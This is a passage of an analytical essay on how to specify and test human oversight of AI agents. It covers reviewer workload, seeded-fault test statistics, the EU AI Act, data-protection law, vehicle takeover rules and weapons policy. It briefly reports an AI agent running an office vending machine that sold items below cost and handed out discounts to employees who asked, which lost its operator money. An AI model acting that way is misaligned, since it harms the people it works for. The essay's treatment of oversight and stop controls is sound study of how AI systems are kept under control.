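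The design of the screen can shift people's threshold without affecting their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence than those who worked alone to declare a theme present, and those who knew more about the task were no less affected. A study of lay people solving word puzzles doesn't show how far the threshold of the benefits office's caseworkers would move, but it is a good reason to include the screen in the version clause and to test again after a redesign.

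### The time budget and the machine's pace

The wait in the queue, the 12-minute check and the cancellation all have to fit within the four hours, and the wait can take up most of that time. If it takes five minutes to cancel a suspension, a case can wait no longer than 223 minutes before a caseworker opens it. The four hours should include only time when caseworkers are on duty. Otherwise, a suspension that the agent proposes at 5 p.m. takes effect at 9 p.m., when no caseworker is there to stop it.

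The office has three caseworkers, who can each spend six hours a day checking cases. Their 1,080 minutes are enough for 90 cases, or 15% of the total. If they choose cases at random, those 90 include four or five wrong suspensions, and the caseworkers stop about three. They still catch 71% of the wrong suspensions they check, but only 11% of all wrong suspensions.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general condition for substantive review:

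$$V \times L \le C$$

$V$ is the number of outputs that need review in a period, $L$ is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and $C$ is the reviewer time available. In the benefits office, $V \times L$ is 7,200 minutes and $C$ is 1,080. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that an organisation's oversight becomes nominal if it persistently breaks the condition. If the three caseworkers opened all 600 cases, they could spend an average of only 108 seconds on each. The chain of probabilities assumes 12 minutes per case, so it would no longer apply.

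Full review takes 20 caseworkers, who together can check 100 cases an hour. But if the agent released all 600 proposals at nine in the morning, 200 suspensions would still take effect before anyone had looked at them. The operating conditions therefore limit proposals by the hour as well as by the day.

The averages also leave out irregular arrivals and repeat work. If cases arrive on average as fast as caseworkers can check them, a backlog from one busy hour may never clear. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), AI assistance can reduce the average time people spend on a task but make the average case wait longer, partly because mistakes that get through come back as new cases. In the benefits office, somebody also has to decide again on the roughly 50 suspensions that caseworkers stop each day, rightly or wrongly. The office should therefore track its longest waits and not assume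 that 20 people are enough because the daily totals match.

If the office can't hire 17 more caseworkers, it has to slow the agent down. With three on duty, the limit is 15 proposals an hour and 90 a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and require the system to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers if the load exceeds it. If an action leaves less time than a competent reviewer needs, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would rely on limits set in advance rather than on review.

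The office could instead check only the riskiest cases, which would probably catch more faults than random selection if it can tell which cases are risky. It would be hard to guess from the agent's accuracy how much review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The office would have to measure how much review its own agent needs, and measure it again for each new version. It would also have to admit that the guarantee can't cover suspensions nobody checks, because they have no overseer.

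### When a condition lapses

Sooner or later a caseworker will fall ill, or the supplier will update the model without warning. If the guarantee stops applying then, the agent goes on suspending payments with less protection than before. The requirement therefore has to specify what the system does next. In the template, the caseworkers' switch becomes a gate, so pending suspensions wait until someone approves them. The office could also treat a three-hour wait in the queue as a lapse, which would stop the agent before any case ran out of time.

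This default suits benefits because the office can usually correct an overpayment more easily than a claimant can recover from losing rent money. It would be wrong for a process plant, where an abrupt shutdown can itself be dangerous. Whatever the default is, the agent should not be responsible for carrying it out. Srivastava counts a limit on an AI system's authority only if something outside the model enforces it.

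An organisation can also plan a reduced mode. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation whose automated checking tool breaks down. Without the tool, its staff detect 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, but 79% if the organisation tolerates a 20% false-alarm rate. Although these figures are simulated, the benefits office could also accept more false alarms when its wage database is offline, provided that it has written the higher limit into the requirement beforehand. A promise to train more caseworkers is no substitute, because new staff can't help with decisions due before they finish training.

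### How many seeded faults a claim needs

Catching ten seeded faults out of ten proves very little. A team that catches only 75% of faults will do it about once in 18 attempts. To claim a hit rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the office needs a test that a team at or below 95% would pass no more than 5% of the time. If the cases are independent, a team with a true hit rate of 95% catches all of $n$ faults with probability $0.95^n$, so

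$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The office therefore needs 59 seeded faults with no misses. To claim 99%, it needs 299. Srivastava gives the same formula and calculates that 99.9% requires 2,995.

Even very good teams often fail a test that allows no misses. A team of caseworkers that catches 99% of faults has only a 55% chance of catching all 59. The office can allow some misses if the test includes more faults. One miss in 93 or three misses in 153 would support the same claim. The 99% team would pass the 153-fault test about 93% of the time.

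The office has to choose its test plan before it starts. A team just short of 95% passes the 59-fault test about once in 20 attempts, so an office that keeps retesting will eventually pass and could report only that result. Srivastava requires organisations to set the threshold in advance, and calls a claim "unresolved" if the results are too uncertain to show that it has been met. If the caseworkers miss one of the 59 faults, the results support only a hit rate of about 92% or more, so the office can't claim 95%, even though the true rate may be that high.

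False alarms need a separate test, using suspensions that experts have confirmed are sound. To show that the caseworkers' true false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the office needs them to wrongly block no more than 12 of 400 sound suspensions, or 3%. Including more sound cases also makes the estimate of sensitivity, $d'$, more precise. Gan and Gan calculate that in one of their simulated organisations, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates $d'$ with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 reduces the error to 0.16.

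All these numbers depend on the cases being independent, but cases that the same person judges aren't. Someone who misreads one payslip will probably misread similar ones. Suppose that 18 of the 20 caseworkers catch every fault, while the other two approve everything unread. The team's hit rate is 90%. If the office assigns each of the 59 seeded faults to a caseworker at random, the team has about a 1 in 500 chance of passing. If it gives all 59 to one caseworker chosen at random, the team has a 9 in 10 chance.

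Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases each person judges and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are. $\rho$ is 0 if who judges a case makes no difference, and 1 if each person gets every case right or every case wrong. With $\rho$ at 0.2 and six faults for each of the 20 caseworkers, 120 seeded faults give only as much information as 60 independent ones, so the office needs about twice as many faults as the simple formula suggests.

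With only three caseworkers, no number of faults would be enough. At the same value of $\rho$, their results could never give more information than 15 independent cases, because three people are a small sample of caseworkers in general. The office could still test each of the three thoroughly and make a claim about them alone, but that guarantee would lapse when one of them left.

### A feature, an exam or a caught fault

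Seeding faults on this scale is expensive, so organisations have a reason to prefer requirements that are easier to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between simple checklists and experiments with real overseers. Their sample checklist items include a stop button and adequate training. The benefits office could word its requirement in three ways:

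| Requirement | What a pass shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers can cancel any suspension from their screen | The means of intervention exists | Whether anyone uses it on the right cases, and in time |
| Every caseworker passes an exam on how the agent matches wages and where it goes wrong | Caseworkers understand the agent when someone asks them about it | Attention, workload, time pressure and authority |
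| Caseworkers stop at least 95% of seeded faults within four hours | People, software and working conditions together deal with these faults | Faults that nobody thought to seed, and the reasons for a miss |

An inspector needs only a few minutes to check whether a feature exists, and if it is missing, the guarantee fails. Srivastava treats a claim of oversight as refuted if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action. But checking for a cancel button would not distinguish an office with 20 caseworkers from one with three.

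An exam can identify people who don't understand the agent before they start work, but it is much weaker evidence of how people will behave later. A caseworker who can define automation bias in an exam might still follow the agent's incorrect advice. Gan and Gan cite a research review which found that experts, too, follow incorrect automated advice, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

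Only the seeded-fault test measures what the guarantee promises, though how well people do on such tests is a separate matter. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that the test takes money and expertise in studying users, that its results may not carry over to another setting, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it. They suggest adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. That seems too lenient for this guarantee, because a checklist can give a clear answer about the cancel button without showing whether anyone catches faults. But they also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible one. An office that has committed itself to catching all 59 seeded faults can't use that argument if it misses one.

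Seeding can't entirely replace the exam, because the agent may develop a new kind of fault that no earlier test included. A caseworker who understands how the agent matches wages is more likely to recognise the new fault than one who has only learned what the old ones look like. The office could therefore make passing the exam a condition for doing the job and use the seeded faults to test the guarantee.

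### Harms with no agreed right answer

Seeding a fault requires somebody to know the right answer. Whether certain wages belong to a claimant is a question of fact, but people disagree about what makes a series of suspensions unfair. Langer and colleagues (2025) point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, and ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one kind of unfairness.

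For example, suppose the agent examines 1,000 claims from younger people, of whom 200 are not entitled to payment, and 1,000 from older people, of whom 100 are not. It correctly suspends all 300, but also suspends 20 younger and 10 older people who are entitled. In both groups, one suspension in 11 is wrong, so by that standard the agent treats them equally. But an entitled younger person has a 2.5% risk of wrongly losing payments (20 out of 800), compared with 1.1% for an entitled older person (10 out of 900), so the agent is unfair to the young by this second standard.

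Langer and colleagues (2024) accept that an organisation has to choose a standard of fairness before it can treat unfairness as an error to detect. The benefits office might choose equal risk for entitled claimants. A caseworker with a single file couldn't tell whether that standard was being met, so the overseer would have to be someone who sees the totals. To test that person, the office could prepare simulated weekly reports, some with a gap between the groups and some without, and count the hits and false alarms as before. Each trial would be a whole report instead of one case, so 59 trials would take much more work.

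The office can also test for consistency without deciding who is right. It could prepare pairs of files that are identical except for the claimant's nationality, and give the files in each pair to different caseworkers. If the caseworkers tend to stop more payment suspensions for one nationality, nationality is affecting their decisions. Equal results would not prove much, since the caseworkers could be treating everyone equally badly.

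So the objection limits what a guarantee can cover, but it doesn't rule out guarantees about wages. For fairness, the office should promise only that its staff detect departures from the standard it has named. Claimants who reject that standard have no reason to be reassured, and testing won't settle their disagreement. The office should also list the harms it can't test for, because caseworkers who know they are scored on mismatched wages may pay less attention to everything else.

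## What civilian law and standards ask of the overseer

Some laws on human oversight require only that a person take part in a decision, while others require that the person be able to intervene. A law could also require a result, such as the 95% hit rate that the benefits office set for its caseworkers, but the main civilian texts do not. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes the overseer's abilities in some detail. According to Langer and colleagues, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

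### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in education, hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. Software that proposes to suspend benefits would count as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market (in the example, a software company), and the deployer, which uses it (the benefits office).

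Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, documentation and accuracy. The overseer therefore has to deal with the faults that the other safeguards missed, which may well be the hardest to see.

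The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, it must supply the system so that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
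| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Caseworkers know that the agent sometimes picks up a stranger's wages, and can see which wages it used | How many bad matches they must detect |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen warnings tell them that people tend to accept a machine's proposals | Whether the warnings lead them to accept fewer wrong proposals |
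| Correctly interpret the output | They know that "income found" means a possible match and doesn't prove that the claimant has a job | How often they must be right, and at what pace |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | They can cancel a suspension or restore a payment | Whether they have time to find the cases that need it |
| Intervene in the system, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A supervisor can halt the agent without leaving claims half processed | How soon after the first sign of a fault they must be able to do so |

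The first three items correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. The article deals much less with whether overseers can stay attentive for a whole shift, and it does not address whether they want to do the job well.

The word "enabled" allows two readings. On a lenient reading, the software company complies if a competent person with enough time could oversee the agent, so a good manual and a cancel button might be enough. On a stricter reading, people can oversee the agent "effectively" only if ordinary caseworkers actually catch its mistakes at the volume for which the company sells it. The stricter reading fits the article's purpose better, because a caseworker who could have caught a mistake but didn't has not reduced the risk to anyone. However, the article requires only that oversight "shall aim" to reduce risk, and a company can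 aim to reduce risk without succeeding.

Courts will not be able to choose between these readings for some time. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that summer through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

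Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A rule on workload would fit naturally here, since Article 14 mentions neither staffing nor review time. The software company could supply an excellent screen to an office that has three caseworkers for 600 cases a day. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough colleagues to do the work, but the Act sets no ratio of staff to cases.

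The provider is often better placed to specify the ratio, because it can test the system with users before selling it. Article 14 lets the provider specify measures for the deployer to implement, such as a limit of five proposals an hour for each caseworker. If the provider specifies nothing and the deployer never measures its own staff, each can blame the other for the workload.

### The two-person check

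The Act comes closest to prescribing what overseers must do in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a gate in the sense of the first section, because no action follows without their confirmation.

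Even so, the rule doesn't require the two people to be right. As with a second caseworker in the benefits office, the second check adds little if the same evidence misleads both. That is likely here, because false matches tend to involve people who look alike. The word "separately" should at least stop the second person from simply countersigning the first's decision.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to someone's arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

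### Being aware of a bias is different from resisting it

Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A caseworker who is aware of this tendency can still approve a file with a stranger's wages in it late in the workday. Given the research Gan and Gan cite on training and instructions, an on-screen warning is unlikely to prevent that.

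Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine this duty in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the causes of automation bias, which include both the system's design and the context in which people use it. They also question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk of bias directly, and they discuss how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. They suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias.

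Part of the difficulty is that bias can be proved only by comparison. If a caseworker approves a wrong suspension, an inspector can't tell from that one case whether she deferred to the agent or misread the payslip, as she might have done without the agent. The office could give similar files to two groups of caseworkers and show only one group the agent's proposal. If the group without the proposal finds 85 of 100 bad wage matches and the group with it finds 70, the agent's advice is probably making people less careful. The office could then change the screen and repeat the comparison. A rule limiting this difference could be enforced in a way that a rule about awareness can't, although small offices would struggle to recruit enough caseworkers for the comparison.

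### What the standards were meant to settle

EU product law usually leaves such details to technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so a standard on human oversight could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14.

When Langer and colleagues wrote in spring 2025, the relevant standards were still in development. They note that CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, were working on a "Trustworthiness Framework" for AI, and that the international bodies ISO and IEC had reached the committee-draft stage with ISO/IEC 42105, which deals specifically with human oversight. Neither project had yet given providers a settled threshold for effective oversight or a settled way to test for it.

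Langer and colleagues explain why such a standard is hard to write. A checklist can turn each part of Article 14 into an item, but it is not obvious when to stop adding detail. An item on the overseer's training raises the question of which skills to cover, and an item on working conditions raises the question of how long a shift may last. The answers also depend on the job, so a single hit rate for all jobs would make little sense. Someone who supervises autonomous vehicles may have to stay vigilant for hours, while someone who reviews hiring or credit decisions may need training in moral reasoning.

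A standard could avoid this problem by specifying the form of the claim and letting the provider set the numbers. It could require every provider to fill in a template like the benefits office's and to publish the test that produced the figures. Buyers could then compare products, and a regulator could reject a figure that was too low for the risk. Providers would have a reason to choose easy faults and generous time budgets, so the regulator would still need to judge whether the claim covered the dangers that matter.

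Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act leaves providers much discretion and gives industry a large role in setting standards, which could weaken the constraints on AI agents. A company that helps write the rules for oversight has an obvious reason to prefer checklists to seeded-fault tests, which might show that its customers' staff miss most of the errors.

### "Meaningful" involvement in data-protection law

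The AI Act requires oversight because a system is dangerous, whereas data-protection law restricts some decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but in several of them the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. If a caseworker takes a real part in each suspension, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't cover it.

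This is the incentive for humanwashing that Wilson and colleagues describe. European data-protection authorities try to counter it in their guidelines, which discount token gestures and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement".

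None of this specifies how an organisation could prove that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. Records of overturned decisions help a little, but a month with none could mean either that the caseworkers were careless or that the agent made no mistakes. The organisation can only tell which by testing the caseworkers on cases with known errors.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a stricter approach in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a wide-ranging report that draws on evidence about software that profiles prisoners and flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The Committee concludes that having a human in the loop does not by itself make for meaningful involvement. As Crick (2026) summarises its reasoning in *Human rights in the loop*, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective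 view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises a UK government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds an engineering requirement that the reviewer also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

Independence is a useful addition because an organisation can test it. The benefits office could adapt its paired-file test by marking one of two identical files "suspend" and the other "continue". Caseworkers who judge the evidence for themselves would reach much the same decision on both. If they suspend 80% of the files marked "suspend" and 20% of those marked "continue", their decisions depend heavily on the label. A manager who sees only a flag against a worker's name, and no record of its cause, would almost certainly fail this test.

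According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants ministers to use their existing powers under the UK GDPR to make clear that a person's mere presence is not enough. It also wants organisations to give people enough information to challenge automated decisions. The UK's data-protection regulator, however, told the Committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

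The information given to affected people could help with control as well as with appeals. A claimant who learns that her payments will stop because of wages from a warehouse in another city knows immediately that the wages aren't hers, whereas a caseworker has to work it out from the file. She can give the caseworker the missing cue if the office tells her in time to reply before the suspension takes effect. A complaint made after the money has stopped can only repair the harm. Four hours would be too short for most people to reply, so the office would need a longer time budget.

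The Committee's proposals have not become law. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government's response did not commit it to a dedicated AI Bill or a statutory oversight body. Ministers say they will keep the existing framework under review. The prime minister has nevertheless called for international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI "is going wrong and step in", in the words of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This is close to a human control guarantee, but the government has not yet said how anyone would check it. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

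### Should an agency have to prove that oversight works?

In an article on government algorithms, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued, in Crick's summary, that they often assume people can do things that research suggests they can't do reliably. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency must show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

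One reply is that imperfect oversight may still be better than none. The benefits office's caseworkers fall far short of the 95% requirement, but if the office dismissed them and kept the agent, all 30 claimants whom the agent wrongly tries to suspend each day would lose their money, instead of about nine. Most people would probably accept the caseworkers blocking some sound suspensions to prevent that.

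The reply assumes that the office will use the agent with or without human review. Suppose instead that its lawyers would have rejected the agent without human review, and approved it because the caseworkers were there. Then the nine wrong suspensions that get through each day result from relying on the caseworkers, though a full comparison would also count the mistakes staff made before the office had the agent. So the reply is a good reason to keep imperfect reviewers on a system that is already running, but a poor reason to approve a new system, which is the decision Green's proposal addresses.

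A more serious objection is that small organisations might give up useful systems because they can't afford the testing. The agency could reduce this cost by collecting the evidence during a trial in which the agent proposes suspensions but none takes effect. Caseworkers would review real proposals mixed with seeded faults, and nobody would lose money if they missed a fault.

The people in the process may also serve other purposes. Crick cites Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who list several roles for humans in automated systems, including justifying decisions, slowing them down and acting as an interface. A caseworker who rarely catches errors may still be the only person who can explain a suspension to a claimant. That could justify employing her, but not telling the public that she controls the agent.

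### Agents that act at speed

These rules are hard to apply to AI agents because an agent takes many actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a conventional system produces an output for someone to use. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the EU Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so Article 14 may not apply to them. They also find its approach ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own.

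An experiment in which the company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine illustrates the problem. The agent found suitable drinks and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. By the end of the month, the business had lost money. An overseer with the power to override any individual sale might have seen nothing worth overriding, because shops ordinarily offer discounts and the fault lay in the pattern of sales. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO". The improvement didn't carry over to the *Wall Street Journal*'s office, where the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

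Since nobody can approve every action of such an agent, developers and governments increasingly favour requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's framework for AI agents, for example, calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Between checkpoints, oversight can take other forms, such as live monitoring, review in batches, or a second AI system that alerts a person.

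Checkpoints make the overseer's workload manageable, but they also determine which faults the overseer sees. They set the coverage in Manheim and Homewood's formula. A rule that catches every payment above a certain amount is fairly easy to write, but unusual behaviour is much harder to define. If the agent determines what counts as unusual, the overseer will miss any mistake that the agent does not recognise as unusual. An auditor should therefore seed faults between the checkpoints as well as at them.

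Many proposals would also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for an agent whose version and tasks stay the same. But a good record shows how rarely the agent goes wrong, and is little evidence of whether its overseer would notice an error. The overseer also gets less practice when fewer actions need approval.

Between checkpoints, control depends on stopping the agent and undoing what it has done. Article 14 requires a way to halt the system "in a safe state". For an agent halfway through moving 600 claims to a new database, it isn't obvious what that state is. If it halts at once, some claimants may be in both databases and others in neither. Developers have responded with less drastic controls. IBM's framework for agents starts by slowing the agent's use of tools and isolating sensitive resources, and ends with a shutdown from which the agent can't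 recover. Google Cloud has recommended grouping actions into batches that a person can reverse as a unit. Singapore's guidance requires the stop to run on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with.

Rollback can't undo everything, however well it is engineered. If the agent writes to a claimant's landlord to say that her housing payments have stopped, the office can restore the payments, but it can't make the landlord forget the letter. Speed makes this worse. Suppose that an agent acts once a second, that one action in 20 is irreversible, and that an overseer needs 30 seconds to notice a fault, understand it and press stop. By then the agent has taken 30 more actions, and on average one or two of them can't be reversed.

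The office could require approval for every irreversible action instead, but at that pace the overseer would get 180 requests an hour, or one every 20 seconds. If a proper check takes two minutes, one overseer can handle 30 an hour. The office would have to employ six overseers, slow the agent to a sixth of its speed, or bar it from most irreversible actions. A duty to provide a stop button doesn't require the office to choose among these options.

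## What vehicle and weapons rules require of human control

Regulators of cars and weapons have spent longer than regulators of AI agents dealing with machines that act faster than people can supervise them. UN rules for automated cars set many limits in seconds. Weapons rules mostly call for human judgement without defining how much, and governments disagree about whether the latest text adds anything to existing law.

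### How a car hands back control

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along motorway-type roads. It took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists amendments, in force since January 2023, that raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes.

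While the system is on, it performs the driving task "instead of the driver", as the UK's approval body puts it in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The driver may look away from the road but has to be ready to take over. The regulation sets out how that happens:

1. The car monitors whether the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat and belted. The car must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown otherwise in the past 30 seconds.
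2. If the driver seems unavailable, the car gives a warning. After 15 seconds without a suitable response, it must issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over.
3. The car also issues a transition demand when it detects a failure or reaches a situation it can't handle, such as the end of the motorway. The demand combines a visual signal with sound or vibration and has to intensify within four seconds. The car also suspends whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays, a requirement that MarkLines, a car-industry information service, describes.
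4. The car keeps driving, normally for at least ten seconds, while it waits for the driver.
5. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure it may do this without waiting ten seconds.

Suppose a driver falls asleep just after showing two signs of being available. The car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for 15 seconds and then wait another 10 before starting to stop. At 130 km/h it covers about two kilometres in those 55 seconds, and needs roughly another 160 metres to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the car is still driving itself, with the driver as a backup and the automatic stop in case the driver fails too.

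This is what Gaube and colleagues call a handover, and it begins only if the car detects that it needs the driver to take over. If the car misclassifies a white truck as sky, it will not issue a transition demand for the truck, so the ten seconds never start. The driver can override the system at any time, but someone who is legitimately watching a film is unlikely to see the truck. The car's design and testing therefore have to protect against such mistakes.

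### Ten seconds and the slowest drivers

In experiments, most drivers take over in much less than ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages they collected ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device, and a car can switch off its own screen but not the driver's phone. The effect of practice suggests that drivers who get their first transition demand after months of uneventful commuting would take longer than the laboratory averages.

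In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no urgency. Their 26 participants, driving a simulator at motorway speed, took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of the slow ones may have seen no need to hurry. Still, anyone setting a time limit needs to know how common slow drivers are, and 26 people are too few to show that. Even if all 26 had taken over within ten seconds, we could conclude only that at least 89% of drivers do so, at the 95% confidence level that the benefits office used.

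Regulation 157 can allow for drivers who respond slowly because the car stops if they don't take over, although a car standing in a motorway lane is also dangerous. Drivers who respond too quickly are a less obvious problem. The rule gives them ten seconds to take over but doesn't make them use the time, so someone startled by the alarm may seize the wheel after two seconds and steer into a car they haven't seen.

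### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

The regulation has a partial safeguard against this. During a transition demand, the system switches off only if the driver is holding the steering wheel and appears attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head in a way that suggests they are attending to the driving. A camera can establish that the driver's eyes point towards a lorry, but not that the driver has realised the lorry is braking.

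*How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured how long that kind of understanding takes. The study's 34 participants watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving once clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

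By that measure, ten seconds is about enough to learn where the other cars are, but too little to judge their speeds well. The participants were watching a screen instead of driving. A driver can often stay safely in lane without knowing every other car's speed, but one who has to change lanes to avoid an obstacle needs to know how fast the car behind is approaching.

Drivers also need time to steady their steering after taking over. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that this took around 35 to 40 seconds in a simulator. A test that measures only the time until drivers put their hands on the wheel would miss almost all of that period.

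An inspector could test a driver's understanding by staging a takeover that requires it. In a simulator, the transition demand could come as an obstacle appears ahead and a faster car approaches in the next lane. The inspector would count how many drivers avoid both. This test would cost more than timing the alarm, and its results would depend on which hazards the inspector chose, as in any test that uses seeded faults.

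### Drivers who have to keep watching

A separate UN regulation, number 171, covers driver control assistance systems. These may steer and brake for long periods, but they don't take over the whole driving task, so the driver remains responsible, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn the driver if not.

The driver's job here is to notice mistakes that the car has missed, which is harder than responding to a transition demand. The safety driver of an Uber test car failed to do this before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The regulation can't guarantee ten seconds for this, because the time available depends on how far away the pedestrian is when the mistake becomes visible. A driver therefore has to be more vigilant in a car that automates less, and warnings to keep hands on the wheel or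 eyes on the road enforce only the visible signs of vigilance.

The UN's vehicle regulators have also drafted rules that cover automated driving beyond lane keeping. These rules rely heavily on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. If the company relies on a driver or remote operator, the safety case should include evidence that this person can do the job.

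### "Appropriate levels" of judgement

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". American officials have defended the word as deliberately flexible, because the amount of judgment needed depends on the weapon and where it is used. They have also preferred "judgment" to "control". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where and when to launch a weapon, even if nobody supervises it afterwards.

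Other parts of the directive are more specific. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The tests have to show that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it breaks off or prompts the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for switching it on and off. If developers change the weapon after operational testing, they have to test it again.

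Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised defences that intercept sudden attacks on bases or ships and do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

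A weapon can fail this process, for instance by leaving its permitted area during a trial. But the process can approve a weapon without anyone measuring how well its operators judge targets. Senior officials can read about the operators' training and the screen design and still not know how many wrong targets an operator would catch at the pace of battle. Testers could measure this by including ambulances and other legally protected objects among the targets proposed to operators.

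### The text that states adopted in September 2026

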